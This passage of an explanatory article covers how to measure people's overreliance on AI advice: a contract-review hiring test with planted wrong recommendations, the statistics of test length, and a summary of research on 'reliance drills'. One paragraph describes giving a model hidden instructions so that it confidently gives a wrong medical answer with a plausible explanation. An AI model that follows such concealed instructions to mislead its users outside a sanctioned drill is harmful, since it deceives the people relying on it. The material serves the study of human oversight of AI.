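| Right first answers kept after wrong advice | 7 of 8 (88%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Delayed unaided block | 29 of 40 (73%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

Irene knows more about contracts than Paul, but an employer who saw only their assisted scores could not choose between them. Across both unaided blocks and the first answers, she got 103 of 140 clauses right and Paul got 75. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

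The evidence about reliance is weaker. When bad advice contradicted a right answer, Paul gave up his answer in four of six cases and Irene gave up hers in one of eight. If they were equally inclined to keep a right answer, chance would still produce a gap this large about 9% of the time. The company can be more confident that Paul accepts good advice more readily than Irene, since that comparison is based on 33 answers.

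Neither delayed score suggests much change over the month, but the new clauses may have been harder, which could hide some learning. The company could check this by asking experienced reviewers to take both unaided blocks and comparing their scores. To learn whether the checker helped or hindered the candidates, the company would need other candidates who spent the month without it.

To decide which candidate the company should hire, suppose the checker is right 95% of the time at work and both candidates respond to right and wrong advice as they did in the test.

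| Expected mistakes per 1,000 clauses | Irene | Paul |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the checker is right | 119 | 20 |
| Where the checker is wrong | 21 | 42 |
| Total | 140 | 62 |

Paul would make fewer than half as many mistakes as Irene, so an employer who cares only about joint performance should choose him. Yet a person who copied every recommendation would make only 50 mistakes. Irene would miss half as many of the checker's mistakes as Paul, so she would be the better choice if the company mainly wants a reviewer to catch them. She would also be better for training new staff, or for working through a backlog when the checker is down.

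As with Ruth and Tom, the ranking depends on the software. Irene and Paul tie when the checker is right 80% of the time, as it was in the test.

The results also suggest what each of them needs to learn. Irene lost six marks in the assisted block by ignoring good recommendations, so she might improve if the company showed her how often the checker is right and on which kinds of clause. Paul needs to learn more about contracts. Telling him to be more sceptical could make things worse, because he would probably reject good recommendations along with bad ones.

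### How many wrong-advice items a test needs

If a candidate's true rate of right answers on wrong-advice items is *p*, and the test has *n* such items, the standard error of her observed rate is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Ruth, in the earlier example, had a true rate of 0.64. The table gives the standard error for someone like her and the length of assisted block the tester would need.

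| Wrong-advice items | Standard error | Assisted items needed if 20% of advice is wrong | Assisted items needed if 5% is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.34 | 10 | 40 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 60 | 240 |
| 40 | 0.08 | 200 | 800 |

With two items, Ruth would get both wrong about 13% of the time and look completely dependent on the tool. With 12, her observed rate would usually fall between 0.37 and 0.91. With 40, the range would still be 0.49 to 0.79. Comparing two people is even harder because both rates are uncertain. Retention rates, like Joan's, are based on even fewer items.

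At a minute per clause, a block with 40 wrong recommendations would take more than three hours if a fifth of all recommendations were wrong, and more than 13 hours if the checker were as accurate as it is at work. Making half of the recommendations wrong would cut the block to 80 minutes, but it would also give candidates good reason to ignore the checker.

Groups are easier to measure than individuals. If reviewers' true rates varied with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average for 50 reviewers who each saw 12 wrong-advice items would have a standard error of about 0.03. A company could therefore use a one-hour test to estimate its staff's average reliance, even though the estimate for any one person would be imprecise. It should report each person's result as a range rather than label anyone "overreliant".

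### Keeping the test from changing what it measures

Planted mistakes can make people warier, as they did in the life-support simulation. The contract test therefore gives no feedback until the end, and the assisted block starts with a run of correct recommendations.

This precaution works better for some candidates than for others. Irene recognises many of the wrong recommendations without feedback, so she may grow warier as the test goes on. Paul misses most of them and could finish believing the checker is excellent. The test may therefore exaggerate the difference between their everyday habits. The company could compare each candidate's early and late responses to wrong advice, but with six items in each half, only a large change would show up.

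The order of the blocks also matters. Candidates who start with the unaided block get practice that helps them in the assisted one, but they may be more tired by then. Starting with the assisted block could be worse, since people in the fractions experiments gave up sooner once the researchers had taken the AI away. For hiring, the fairest design gives everyone the same order, with a few unscored clauses as a warm-up. A company that wants to know how much the checker helps on average should instead randomise both the order and which clauses appear with the checker on.

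To be fair to people who are used to an accurate checker, the company should tell candidates in advance that some recommendations will be wrong, roughly how many, and how each part of the test counts. This will probably make people more careful than they are at work, though perhaps not by much, since the warned recruiters in the job-applicant experiment opened more pages but chose no better. When someone could lose a job because of the result, fairness seems worth some loss of realism. Afterwards, the company should go through the wrong recommendations with the candidates so that nobody starts work believing a false rule.

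### Planting mistakes in live work

A test can only approximate how people behave when they are busy and have stopped thinking about mistakes. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring reliance on the job. In a reliance drill, an organisation deliberately worsens the advice of an AI that its staff use and checks whether they recognise and reject the mistakes. It flags those who don't as potentially over-reliant. Many companies test their employees in a similar way with fake scam emails.

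An organiser can edit the AI's answers by hand or give the AI hidden instructions to mislead. Hunter and colleagues used hidden instructions with GPT-4o mini on a medical exam question about an unusual heart sound. The model usually gave the right answer, a hole between the upper chambers of the heart, but with the hidden instructions it named a narrowed valve and added a plausible explanation.

In their main example, doctors use an AI to draft replies to patients' emails. About one draft in a thousand contains a small medical error, and the software stops the doctor from sending anything during the drill. Doctors can suspend drills when an email is urgent. Hunter and colleagues recommend that organisations take five steps:

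1. Decide what kind of mistake to introduce.
2. Assess the risk.
3. Run the drill.
4. Look for any harm it caused, including to morale.
5. Help people who missed the mistake, starting with a simple warning.

When decisions are irreversible or people have little time, organisers should give more weight to safety than to realism. For nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues rule out live drills and allow drills only in a separate training environment.

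Such rare mistakes would hardly teach anyone to distrust the AI, but they also provide little information. A doctor who sends 20 AI-drafted emails a day would meet one drill every ten weeks, and twelve drills would take more than two years. Judging people on a single drill would be unfair. Suppose 80 of a hospital's 100 doctors catch nine in ten such errors, and the other 20 catch half. One drill each would flag about 18 doctors, including eight from the careful group, while ten of the less careful doctors would pass.

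A doctor may miss a planted error because they don't know the fact in question, rather than because they rely too much on the AI. Someone who distrusts every draft will pass every drill, even if their judgement is poor. To tell these cases apart, the organisation would also need to test staff without the AI and record how often they reject good drafts.

Nobody has yet shown that drills reduce overreliance. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial in which at least about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would have no AI, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice plus one or two altered questions that do not count towards the score, with feedback after each. If drills work, the third group should accept fewer of the AI's ordinary mistakes than the second without doing worse overall. Hunter and colleagues warn that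 drills could instead make people too sceptical or anxious, or lead them to use AI systems that their employer does not monitor.

If the contract company ran drills, it could hold every altered contract until a supervisor had removed the planted mistake, and exclude any contract due that day. Instead of planting mistakes, it could have senior reviewers recheck a random sample of past decisions. If the checker is right 95% of the time, 240 rechecked clauses would include about 12 real mistakes, as many as the test contains. These records would not include first answers, so the company would still need the unaided blocks.
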